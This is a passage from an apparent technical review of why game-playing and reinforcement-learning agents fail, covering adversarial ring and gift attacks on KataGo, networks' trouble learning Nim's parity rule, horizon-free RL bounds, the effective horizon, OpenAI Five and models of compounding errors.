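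Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that always faces an opponent with its own strength and its own way of judging positions gains little by trying strange plans, and it may settle on a rule for judging groups that works in its own games but fails outside them. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in less than 0.1% of ordinary games. At that rate, up to 57,000 of 57 million training games could contain one, so "unvisited" is too strong a word. KataGo probably met some of these rings, but too few for training to favor a better rule.

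Wu has since put more weight on how poorly the network generalizes from one kind of ring to another. Rings differ in size, in whether they have an eye, in how many liberties they have, in whether the group inside is alive, and in whether they are racing another group to fill its liberties first. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces so many of them that the network learns to handle new ones reasonably well. Too little of that skill carries over to rings. On Wu's account, an attacker finds one or two of the many gaps, more or less by accident, and then has no reason to look for the others.

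Rarity alone can't explain a blind spot, because almost every position in the middle of a Go game is new to the program, and KataGo plays most of them very well. A new position causes trouble only when the rules the network has learned don't extend to it. The arms race is the best evidence for Wu's view, because by the end the program had played many games against attackers that built rings, and it still lost to rings with slightly different insides. For a human, one rule covers all these cases, which is to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring is in danger.

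But the arms race doesn't rule out self-play as the cause, since its attackers also converged on narrow strategies. A better test would give a program a much wider range of opponents from the start. Both research teams suggest training against a population of different opponents, as the StarCraft program AlphaStar did, or using methods designed to approach an unexploitable strategy, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues also mention a defender that keeps learning while the attacker looks for weaknesses. They tested none of these defences.

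### A blind spot two or three moves deep

One attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo, the gift attack, works without a ring or a long plan. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. Normally it could capture one stone back at once, but the attacker arranges the stones so that the recapture would break Go's superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. A group of the attacker's that had seemed lost then survives.

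Wu points out that this mistake is only two or three moves deep. Some blind spots, therefore, are not failures to follow long consequences. The network makes this mistake both when it proposes moves and when it estimates who is winning, and search corrects it more easily than the mistakes about rings. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand in a game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, with KataGo limited to one visit. With more visits, the attack requires more precision and becomes hard for a human.

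The gift attack also complicates the idea of an unvisited position. According to Wu, similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where they are usually harmless because the stones arrived in a different order. The exact form of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. When he changed the rule in the positions where it did matter, the network's predictions stayed the same. Its training had therefore included plenty of similar-looking positions, and they had taught it to ignore the one detail that decides this case. (A network's difficulty with exact rules is easier to isolate in a simple game such as Nim.)

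### Training on one hard problem

An earlier experiment with KataGo tested more directly whether changing the training positions can remove a weakness. Igo Hatsuyoron is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The problem contains races between huge groups in which one liberty can decide the result, and early choices whose effects appear up to 100 moves later. Jane Street, a trading firm whose blog carried early reports on KataGo, reports that almost every strong program misjudged the problem, including KataGo.

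In 2019, the project trained KataGo on this problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. It started from an already very strong network and kept nearly the same learning method. The main change was where the games started. About 30% were ordinary games, to preserve KataGo's general strength. The other 70% began from the problem, a sixth of them from its opening position and the rest from later positions in human solutions or in lines that KataGo preferred. The project did not specify which moves were good. It also adjusted the bonus points that White receives for moving second, so that KataGo rated each starting position as roughly even and a single point could decide the game.

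KataGo gradually rediscovered most of the surprising moves human experts had found, though it began to play one of the strangest only in the last few days of training. Its judgments came to depend on differences of a single liberty, and it found apparent mistakes in some published side variations. It also proposed three new moves. Black wins by three points in the best line humans had found, but White wins by one or two in KataGo's line. Human players who studied the new moves found some support for them but no proof that they were right.

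This is good evidence that the old network failed because it lacked suitable experience. A network of the same kind, with nearly the same learning method, learned to handle long, precise fights once it had trained on them. KataGo's developers fixed another weakness similarly, by adding a large collection of complicated opening moves to its training.

However, the run on the problem was informal and had no control group. Nobody tested whether KataGo would have succeeded from the opening position alone, without starting games from later positions that human experts had already identified as important. Even after the training, its evaluation of a line was sometimes badly wrong, and it sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

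The training was also far more concentrated than the first defence against rings. It devoted 70% of the games to variations of one problem, while Wu's ring positions initially made up 0.08% of games and had to prepare KataGo for many different rings. And no one trained an attacker to search for variations that KataGo still got wrong.

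## Fifth explanation: the network does not learn exact rules

The gift attack worked because KataGo's network did not account for a detail that almost never matters. Training pushes a network toward patterns that usually predict the result, and once a pattern is right nearly every time, few errors remain for training to correct. An approximate pattern is harmless in most positions. But some flawless strategies depend on an exact rule, and a network that has only approximated the rule will make mistakes in positions that look ordinary.

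Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that networks learn certain rules of this kind very poorly from play, even when the rules are simple. Their example is Nim, which is mathematically solved, so researchers can check every move a program makes. The January 2026 version of the paper includes controlled tests of whether the network or the learning method causes the problem.

### Nim and its winning rule

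Nim starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can work out who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If any column has an odd number of 1s, the player to move can win by making every column even. Otherwise, that player loses against correct play.

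With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the columns look like this:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the twos column is odd, so a winning move has to change the twos digit of one heap and nothing else. In the heap of 3, that turns 011 into 001, so the player takes two counters and leaves one. In the other heaps, it would turn a 0 into a 1 and make the heap bigger, which the rules don't allow, so only one of the twelve legal moves wins.

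The rule works because a move changes only one heap. When all the columns are even, any move makes at least one of them odd. The other player can then find a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flip its digits in every odd column, which makes the heap smaller and all the columns even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making every column even takes the last counter. After one wrong move by that player, an opponent who knows the rule can do the same and win.

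Nim also matters beyond its own board. In an impartial game, both players have the same moves available in any position. The Sprague–Grundy theorem states that every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, if the last player to move wins. (Working out that size can be extremely hard.)

### Why half the rule is worth nothing

If no heap has more than one counter, the player to move wins when the number of remaining heaps is odd. This odd-or-even function is called parity, and changing any single input reverses its output. If one of 20 such heaps is hidden and is equally likely to hold a counter or be empty, the other 19 give no information about who is winning.

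Larger heaps give the same result. Suppose heaps of 3 and 4 counters are visible, and a hidden third heap is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 7. The player to move is losing only if the hidden heap holds 7. If the visible heaps are 3 and 5, the player is losing only if the hidden heap holds 6. The chance that the player to move is losing is one in eight whatever the visible heaps are. In Go, by contrast, someone who can't see one corner of the board can still make a good guess about who is ahead.

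The argument fully holds only if the hidden heap can be as large as the others. A hidden heap of at most one counter can't make an odd twos column even, so the visible heaps would sometimes be enough to determine who wins.

So a rule that uses all the heaps but one can predict no better than a rule that uses none. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, shogi and Go entirely from self-play, improves by repeatedly training its network on the choices made by its search, which the network guides. In Go, even a crude preference for saving stones helps the search, so this process can start from very little knowledge. In Nim, a partly correct rule may leave both the policy and the value estimate no better than chance. The search then has no good way to choose which moves to examine or to judge where they lead, so the next network trains on choices that are mostly noise.

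Near the end of a game, the search can reach the last counter and get the right answer without the network. But the network has to extend what it learns there to boards with more heaps, where one extra heap can reverse the answer. The game results that train the value estimate are also unreliable, because players can lose from winning positions. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which a modest share of wrong labels made a network's parity predictions no better than guessing.

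### Training on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest also added a heap of 13. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 128 hidden units. Its input was a row with a one for each counter still on the board, a zero for each counter taken, and a marker between heaps. Each round of training used 100 games of self-play.

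| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Visits per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Policy's top choice, compared with chance | Much better | Less of an advantage | Almost the same |
| Accuracy of the value network | 90% | Just over 60% | About 50% |
| Accuracy of always answering "won" | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The value results should be read against the last row, which follows from the winning rule. The player to move is losing in only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions, so a program that always answered "won" would be right 90% of the time, as often as the trained network. The network's score on five heaps is therefore no evidence that it had learned the rule. Zhou and Riis tested the larger boards on 10,000 random positions each. If every position was equally likely to be drawn, the networks did far worse on these boards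 than a program that always answered "won". The policy results are more informative, because the winning move varies between positions and no constant answer would keep finding it.

The program's accuracy varied widely between positions. At the start of the five-heap game, its policy gave a 97.9% probability to the winning move, which is to take all nine counters from the largest heap. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2, but the policy gave 97.4% to reducing it to 1, and the search didn't find the winning move even after more than four million visits. On the seven-heap starting board, the policy gave all moves about the same probability, and the value network rated the resulting positions as roughly even.

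### Is the network to blame?

Two further experiments on the five-heap board were designed to separate the network's limits from those of reinforcement learning. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that had one entry per position and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables' policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. So the search and self-play did produce useful targets, but the network failed to learn much of what they contained. The tables were no better than the network at judging who was winning, but that comparison is weak evidence because always giving the same answer scores 90%.

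The second experiment used the same network on a different game. One player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy is then to always take one counter, which leaves as many turns as possible for later. The policy learned this within ten rounds of training, so the program and its board encoding worked well enough for an easy rule. But "take one" is so much simpler than the rule for Nim that the experiment can't show that parity was the specific obstacle. A harder game without parity would have been a better test.

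The table experiment is the stronger evidence, but only for a board small enough to store in full. A table can't generalise, so it would be useless on a board with 50 heaps too.

### Champions and experts

The five-heap program identified the right opening move but failed in a position one move from the start. Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery to describe this. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. An expert plays the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

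They illustrate the difference with a board that has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. The players then take the 100 single counters one at a time, starting with the opponent, so the first player takes the last. A program needs to memorise only that first move to be a champion on this board. To be an expert, it would also have to handle positions with the heap of two and 57 or 58 single counters, where the right move depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

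A champion can avoid positions it can't play correctly, as long as its opponent can't force them. When the five-heap program moves first, it never reaches the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, because it takes the whole heap of nine, but it can face that position when it moves second. KataGo is neither a champion nor an expert in this strict sense, because the cyclic attack beats it from an empty board.

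A program can score well on measures of playing strength without having learned the exact rule. Zhou and Riis tracked their program's Elo rating, which was based on its results against its own earlier versions. The rating rose quickly on five heaps and more slowly on six, and on seven it levelled off after about 420 rounds. A program can gain rating points by beating weaker versions of itself that don't know the rule either.

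### Comparisons with perfect play

In most games, nobody knows the best move in every position, so nobody can say whether a program is an expert. Chess and Go endgames are an exception. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, against tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with a few pieces left. It counted a move as a mistake only if the move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

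Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, did something similar with Go. They used endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and the rest splits into separate small fights, so an exact solver can find every winning move. The table gives the share of positions in which each program's strong network chose a wrong move. Leela's search used 400 visits and KataGo's used 100.

| Test | Positions | Wrong moves, network alone | Wrong moves, with search |
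|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, three or four pieces | 20.7 million | 0.23% | 0.0035% |
| Go, original puzzles | 22 | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Go, puzzles with clearer boundaries | 22 | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Go, positions from perfect games | 126 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Go, parts of one large puzzle | 371 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Leela's strong chess network made 47,586 mistakes without search and 714 with it. A weak network with very little training made about 2.06 million mistakes without search, or one in every ten positions. Training therefore made an approximate method almost exact in a domain where a difference of one square can decide the result. The remaining mistakes are also consistent with the network having too little experience of some positions. In endgames with a queen against a rook, Leela's network made more mistakes at depths (the number of moves to checkmate) that had fewer positions. Haque and colleagues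 suggest a more direct check, which is to count how often such positions occur in the training games.

These endgames are small, though. Husna and Müller note that some difficult five-piece endgames are far beyond even the strongest network with a deep search.

The Go puzzles require more precision. White can win each of the 22 originals by at most half a point and usually has only one or two winning moves, while there are often four to ten in the easier sets. With 22 puzzles, one success changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. The 126 positions all come from playing out nine of the same puzzles, so they are far from independent. Husna and Müller averaged each result over five runs, which reduces the randomness in KataGo's choices but doesn't enlarge the sample of puzzles.

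KataGo's mistakes in these puzzles look like approximate judgments. It had trouble with long corridors of points whose values differ only slightly, and often preferred a simple capture worth a little less than the best move. In ordinary games the difference would rarely decide the result. Husna and Müller also had KataGo play whole endgames against the exact solver, with 500 visits per move. It kept its win in 90.8% of the games that began from the perfect-game positions. This is closer to testing a champion, because KataGo faces only positions that its own moves and the solver's replies lead to.

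A game-playing program can be far from perfect without anyone noticing. *Awari game score database* (Romein, 2024) describes Awari, an African game in which players move 48 seeds around 12 pits and capture some of them. Science News reported that Romein and Henri Bal calculated the best move and the outcome for all 889,063,398,406 possible positions. They then checked tournament games from 2000 between Marvin and Softwari, two programs that experts had thought almost perfect. According to Husna and Müller, Marvin had chosen a correct move in 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%. These results show that a program's reputation, earned against imperfect opponents, is a poor guide to how often it errs, but both programs are much older than AlphaZero, so their errors don't support a claim about modern networks.

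### Is Nim a fair test?

Nim is unusually hard for networks because an approximate answer helps so little. Approximate judgment is useful in most games, and Zhou and Riis contrast Nim with chess and Go on this point. Some chess positions also depend on parity, for example when a player would be better off not having to move. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim. Leela's policy assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing move and 20.7% to the winning one, but its value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search found it after looking at a few positions. A short calculation like this is much easier than computing a nim-sum over a whole board.

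The LSTM they used for Nim may also have been a poor choice. They acknowledge that it reads the heaps in order, although order makes no difference in Nim, and that they didn't test networks designed to ignore order. They also didn't try newer versions of AlphaZero. Researchers have long known how to hand-build a network that computes parity perfectly, so on small boards the difficulty is in learning the rule.

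The February 2026 revision of *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) tests a more favourable set-up. The board had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, written in binary. The network trained on a million examples labelled with all the winning moves, instead of learning from wins and losses. It still chose a winning move only about 8% of the time, close to chance. Binary encoding and perfect labels weren't enough, at least for a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

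Adding the previous position to the input raised accuracy to 54%, where it stayed for a while before eventually passing 99.9%. The previous position provides a shortcut that avoids adding up the whole board. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, where every column is even, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. This changes 101 to 010, flipping all three digits. The player can restore the columns by flipping the same three digits in another heap, which turns the 4 (100) into a 3 (011).

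The shortcut works only if the opponent moved from a position with even columns, and Riis generated every training example from such a position. A network that relies on the shortcut can preserve a winning position but may be unable to reach one. This would help explain why the networks with two positions as input won only 59.6% of 1,000 games against those with one, when games began from random positions and the networks played without search. Both groups also included networks from early in training. In the earlier paper's terms, the shortcut could help make a champion but not an expert. Riis also reports that learning from wins and losses alone remains difficult, even against a nearly perfect teacher.

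Riis proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't play every Nim position correctly as the board grows without limit, even with an added search whose computation grows only polynomially. He gives this as a mathematical reason for the failure with one position, but a proof about boards of unlimited size can't explain a failure on seven heaps. In a different version of the abstract, Riis describes another way around the limit, where a program plays positions out with several distinct policies and combines the results. That program distinguished won positions from lost ones perfectly.

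People judge a large Nim position by calculation, not at a glance. They write the heaps in binary and work through them one at a time, keeping track of which columns have an odd number of 1s so far. For 20 heaps this takes 19 simple additions. Zhou and Riis propose giving programs "meta-actions" that would let them make notes, perform a logical operation or call a solver before they move. They haven't tested the idea in Nim, where a program would have to learn when to calculate as well as how. In *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the paper's publication in *Machine Learning*, Riis makes the more modest claim that strong performance doesn't prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

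## The opposing view: length alone does not make a task hard

Several of the five explanations describe a difficulty that grows with the length of a task, which could suggest that length itself is the cause. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this view, on the grounds that the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon.

But an agent can use just 148 Q-values to choose among the cliff grid's roughly 67 million sequences of 13 moves, without comparing them all. On this view, a task's difficulty depends on how much the agent has to learn and how clearly its rewards reveal it, and neither has to grow with the number of steps.

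### Counting episodes instead of steps

Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, noted that researchers regarded long tasks as very hard, yet the best mathematical guarantees depended on the horizon only superficially. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove a lower bound that grows with the horizon once those assumptions were removed.

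Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the amount by which the learned policy's average return may fall short of the best possible. According to Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, the conjecture was that some tasks require a number of episodes proportional to

SAH/ε²

A contextual bandit, a task that ends after one action, needs about SA/ε² episodes. Under the conjecture, a 1,000-step task would need about 1,000 times as many.

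To compare short and long tasks fairly, researchers scale the rewards so that no episode can earn more than 1 in total. Otherwise long tasks would look harder because they offer more reward. If every step could earn a point, a policy that fell one point short would miss the entire reward in a one-step task but only a thousandth of it in a 1,000-step task. With the total capped at 1, an ε of 0.1 always means a tenth of the maximum.

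Ruosong Wang, Simon Du, Lin Yang and Sham Kakade refuted the conjecture in 2020, in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* The number of episodes their method needs grows only with the logarithm of H. However, its running time is exponential. Zhang and colleagues then found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and needs, apart from constants and logarithms, about

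SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes. With 20 states, 2 actions and an ε of 0.1, that is 4,000 + 8,000 = 12,000. Lengthening the episodes from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log H, whereas it would have multiplied the conjectured number by 100.

They derive this from a bound on regret, the total reward the agent gives up while learning:

Regret(K) = Σ [V*(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ)]

The sum runs over K episodes. V* is the value of the starting state sₖ under the best policy, and V^πₖ is its value under the policy the agent used in episode k. The regret is at most √(SAK) + S²A, again apart from constants and logarithms, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero as K grows.

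Longer episodes can help the learner because they contain more observations. If the same action in the same state always leads to the same probabilities, an agent that passes through a state 50 times in one episode learns about it 50 times. Chance also does less damage than one might expect. With fixed rewards and a fixed starting state, the variance of the return is the expected sum of the variances that the separate steps contribute:

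Var(return) = E[v₁ + v₂ + … + v_H] ≤ 1/4

Here v₁ is the variance of the next state's value after the first action, and so on. The limit of 1/4 holds because the return always lies between 0 and 1, so a longer episode spreads a limited amount of noise over more steps. Much of Zhang and colleagues' proof bounds this sum without working backward from the last step. Working backward had introduced larger powers of H into earlier results.

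Later work removed even the logarithm. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave a number of episodes that doesn't depend on H, but its dependence on everything else is much worse. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) made such learning computationally feasible. The newest result is in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The table leaves out constants and logarithms of quantities other than H.

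| Result | Episodes needed | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | Logarithmic |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | Logarithmic |
| *Settling the Horizon-Dependence*, 2021 | Exponential in S | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | None |

The 2026 bound matches the one-step task once ε is small enough, but with 20 states, 2 actions and an ε of 0.1, its second term comes to about two trillion episodes, compared with 8,000 for the second term in the 2020 bound. The older bound is far better for any realistic episode length, even with its logarithm, so the newer one is of theoretical interest.

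### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees cover some strategies that allow no mistakes. Suppose an agent has to walk around a loop of 20 cells 500 times, any wrong move loses the episode, and the only reward is 1 at the end. An agent that erred at random on one step in 1,000 would finish about once in 22,000 attempts. But an agent that stores its policy in a table can take the same action every time it returns to a cell. Once the table has the right action for each of the 20 cells, the agent completes all 10,000 steps.

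The combination lock is different because each step has its own correct action. A lock of 10,000 steps has 10,000 positions, so S grows with H. In any task where the agent never returns to a state, an episode of H steps passes through H different states, so S is at least H. A bound that depends on S but not H therefore still grows with the length of the task. Go is such a task because the superko rule forbids repeating a board position, and it has far too many positions for a guarantee based on S to be useful.

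The algorithms also explore deliberately. Zhang and colleagues' method adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, which is larger the less often the agent has tried it, and follows the resulting values. An agent that explores by random deviations gets no such guarantee. (In the Deep Sea experiments described earlier, the bonuses prescribed by theory were also far too large to work in practice.)

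The rules of the task must also stay the same from step to step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such results, gives a standard number of episodes that grows with H³, but most of the gap between this and the results above comes from different conventions. If each step can earn up to 1, the total reward can reach H, and rescaling the maximum total to 1 removes a factor of H². The remaining factor of H appears when each step can have its own transition probabilities. The agent then has to learn H tables instead of one, because it can't use observations from step 3 to learn about step 4.

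### The effective horizon

The programs in common use mostly explore at random, and they succeed on some long tasks and fail on some short ones. To explain which, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed a very simple learner. At each step, it tries every sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it plays at random to the end of the episode, m times over, and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on. The effective horizon is

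H = k + log_A m

with k and m chosen to make it as small as possible while the learner still has an even chance of finding the best policy. (This H is not the number of steps, which Laidlaw and colleagues write as T.) The learner uses T²Aᴴ steps in total, so the cost is exponential in the effective horizon and only quadratic in the actual length.

Consider a task with 50 steps and two actions at each step, where each right action earns a point until the first wrong action, which rules out all later rewards. When the learner plays randomly after its first action, it earns at least 1 point if that action was right and 0 if it was wrong. Trying each action once is enough to identify the right one, and this holds at every later step. The effective horizon is 1, and the learner needs 100 episodes, two for each step.

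Delaying all of these points until the end changes nothing, because the totals are the same. But if the agent gets a single reward, and only when all 50 actions are right, random play after a right first action succeeds about once in 560 trillion (2⁴⁹) attempts, and the effective horizon is close to 50. All three versions are equally long and unforgiving, but the last is harder because it gives no credit for partial success.

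A safe alternative can make random trials misleading. Suppose the first action is a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and a path that pays 1 after ten further correct moves and nothing otherwise. With two actions per step, random play on the second path earns about 0.001 on average, so running more random trials will not make it look better than the certain reward. The learner has to look ahead through all eleven moves. The effective horizon of such a task grows with the length of the path.

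Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state of each task, in some cases tens of millions, to calculate its exact values. They then trained PPO and DQN on each task for five million steps. PPO found the best policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

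The table shows how well two formulas predicted the results. The worst-case formula uses only the length of the task and the number of actions. Rank correlation measures how well each formula ranked the solved tasks by the amount of training they needed. Accuracy is the share of tasks for which the formula correctly predicted success or failure.

| | PPO: rank correlation | PPO: accuracy | DQN: rank correlation | DQN: accuracy |
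|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, from length and number of actions | 0.24 | 63% | 0.15 | 76% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |

Someone who always predicted success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, so a task's length and number of actions were almost no help in predicting success. For example, the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this task within 1.5 million steps, although the worst case is more than 10²⁵ steps.

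The comparison covers tasks of only 10 to 200 steps, some shortened to keep the number of states manageable, so it can't show that length stays harmless at 20,000 steps. The tasks also have no randomness. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out a network's ability to generalize. And calculating the measure requires a complete table of the task, which nobody has for Go.

### OpenAI Five

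OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2, shows that reinforcement learning can work over games far longer than these. A match lasts about 45 minutes and the system chose an action about 7.5 times a second, so a game took roughly 20,000 steps. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

OpenAI Five learned by self-play with PPO and didn't search ahead. By OpenAI's account, training took ten months and covered about 45,000 years of play. OpenAI raised the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. A reward loses half its weight in 46 seconds at the first setting and in about five minutes at the second. Even at 0.9997, a reward 20,000 steps away keeps only 0.25% of its weight. The program therefore played very long games while mostly optimising for rewards within the next several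 minutes.

OpenAI rewarded OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, for progress such as earning gold, gaining experience and destroying enemy buildings, so it didn't have to learn from wins and losses alone. Most of its errors were also recoverable. A character that dies returns after a delay, the team can earn back lost gold, and the other four players can keep defending until then. Destroyed buildings don't return, but a team usually has to lose many before it loses the match. OpenAI Five is therefore strong evidence that length alone does not make a task hard, but it provides little evidence about strategies in which one error loses everything.

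### When a network approximates the values

The guarantees described so far rely on a table, and they may not hold when a compact approximation replaces it. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved in 2019 that learning can take exponentially many episodes even when a simple formula approximates every value well.

Suppose an agent goes left or right 50 times in a tree, and exactly one of the 2⁵⁰ routes pays 1. Each possible move can be assigned a vector of length 1, with any two vectors nearly at right angles. Using the winning move's vector as the weights at each step gives a value close to 1 for that move and close to 0 for every other move. Vectors of about 14,000 numbers are enough to keep every error below 0.1.

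This holds whichever route has the reward, so the agent can't use the lists to identify that route. It still has to try routes until it finds the reward, which takes about 560 trillion episodes on average. A formula can therefore store the answer compactly without making it any easier to find.

That result concerns the search for a reward, a problem that a good set of recorded data would solve. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had such data. The four simulated robotics tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task, they recorded up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times as many as usual in this field, and trained four standard methods on datasets of different sizes.

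None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well below 100%. Using networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix this, and neither did changing the learning rate, batch size or training time. With two cubes or a smaller puzzle, the same methods generally did improve with more data. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because eight cubes also have many more possible arrangements than two.

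Park and colleagues also used a version of the combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions and a loss of one point per step. The data covered every position evenly, so the agent had nothing to explore. They compared a DQN with one-step targets to a DQN that added up 64 rewards before using its next estimate. The one-step DQN got worse faster as the lock grew. Its successive estimates agreed with each other about as well as the 64-step DQN's, but they were much further from the true values.

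Small biases had accumulated along the chain. If each link added an error of 0.05 in the same direction, the total error would be about 205 points over 4,096 links and about 3 points over 64. The measured errors grew with distance from the goal, so they were largest near the start, where a wrong action wastes only one step and the correct values of the two actions therefore differ by one point.

Because the correct Q-values are the same for both versions, this is the best evidence that the number of steps can matter by itself. But it matters because of how the agent learns. The largest of these locks has only 8,192 Q-values, so a table could hold them all exactly. With the moves recorded and no randomness, an agent that filled in the table backward from the goal would have no error to pass on.

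Shortening the chain also helped on the robotics tasks. Multi-step targets improved the results on many of them. On others, including the eight cubes, splitting the policy in two helped, with one part choosing a nearby subgoal and the other choosing actions to reach it. Park and colleagues combined both changes in SHARSA, a method that applies SARSA to jumps between subgoals. Only SHARSA and its variant made real progress on all four tasks, though they didn't master all of them. Multi-step targets also assume that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches, which may not hold when a single step decides the result.

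Policy gradient methods don't build such a chain, and task length affects them less predictably. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that the noise in policy gradient updates depends on how actions are correlated, on the baseline and on the attempts the model makes, so the noise doesn't grow with length by a fixed factor.

Park and colleagues cite the work of Zhang and others as a sign that the problem may have a solution, and ask how to extend the principle to neural networks. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies guarantees of this sort for recorded data, covering both tasks small enough for a table and certain larger ones whose transition probabilities depend linearly on features known in advance. Neither case covers a neural network that has to learn its own features. The theorems for tables show that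 a long task need not require many more episodes when the agent keeps returning to a small set of states and stores an exact value for each. The experiments show that a network can fail on a long task even with ample data if it learns each estimate from the next. In the lock experiment, the 64-step targets reduced that failure without shortening the task.

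## Do small error rates add up over long tasks?

If one wrong step ruins the attempt, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. This arithmetic leads many people to think that length alone makes a task hard. It rests on two assumptions that researchers have tested: errors occur independently at a constant rate, and the agent never recovers from one.

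### The compounding model

If an agent takes each step correctly with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For even odds over 1,000 steps, it needs

p = 0.5^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9993

or about 99.93% per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

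| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. In a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that because a language model writes one token at a time, long answers will almost always be wrong if each token has a fixed chance of introducing an error the answer can't recover from. Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful, because raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement would hardly show up in a test of single steps.

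Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks. Ord measured a task's length by the time a human would need, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

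Random slips on a cliff edge fit both assumptions well when a fall ends the episode. Many other tasks don't, and an agent that can recover from its errors can last much longer. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but repairs 95% of those errors before they do any harm. Only one step in 2,000 then does lasting damage, so the agent has an even chance of completing 1,386 steps without any, compared with 69 steps if it couldn't repair its errors.

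### Recoverable mistakes in imitation learning

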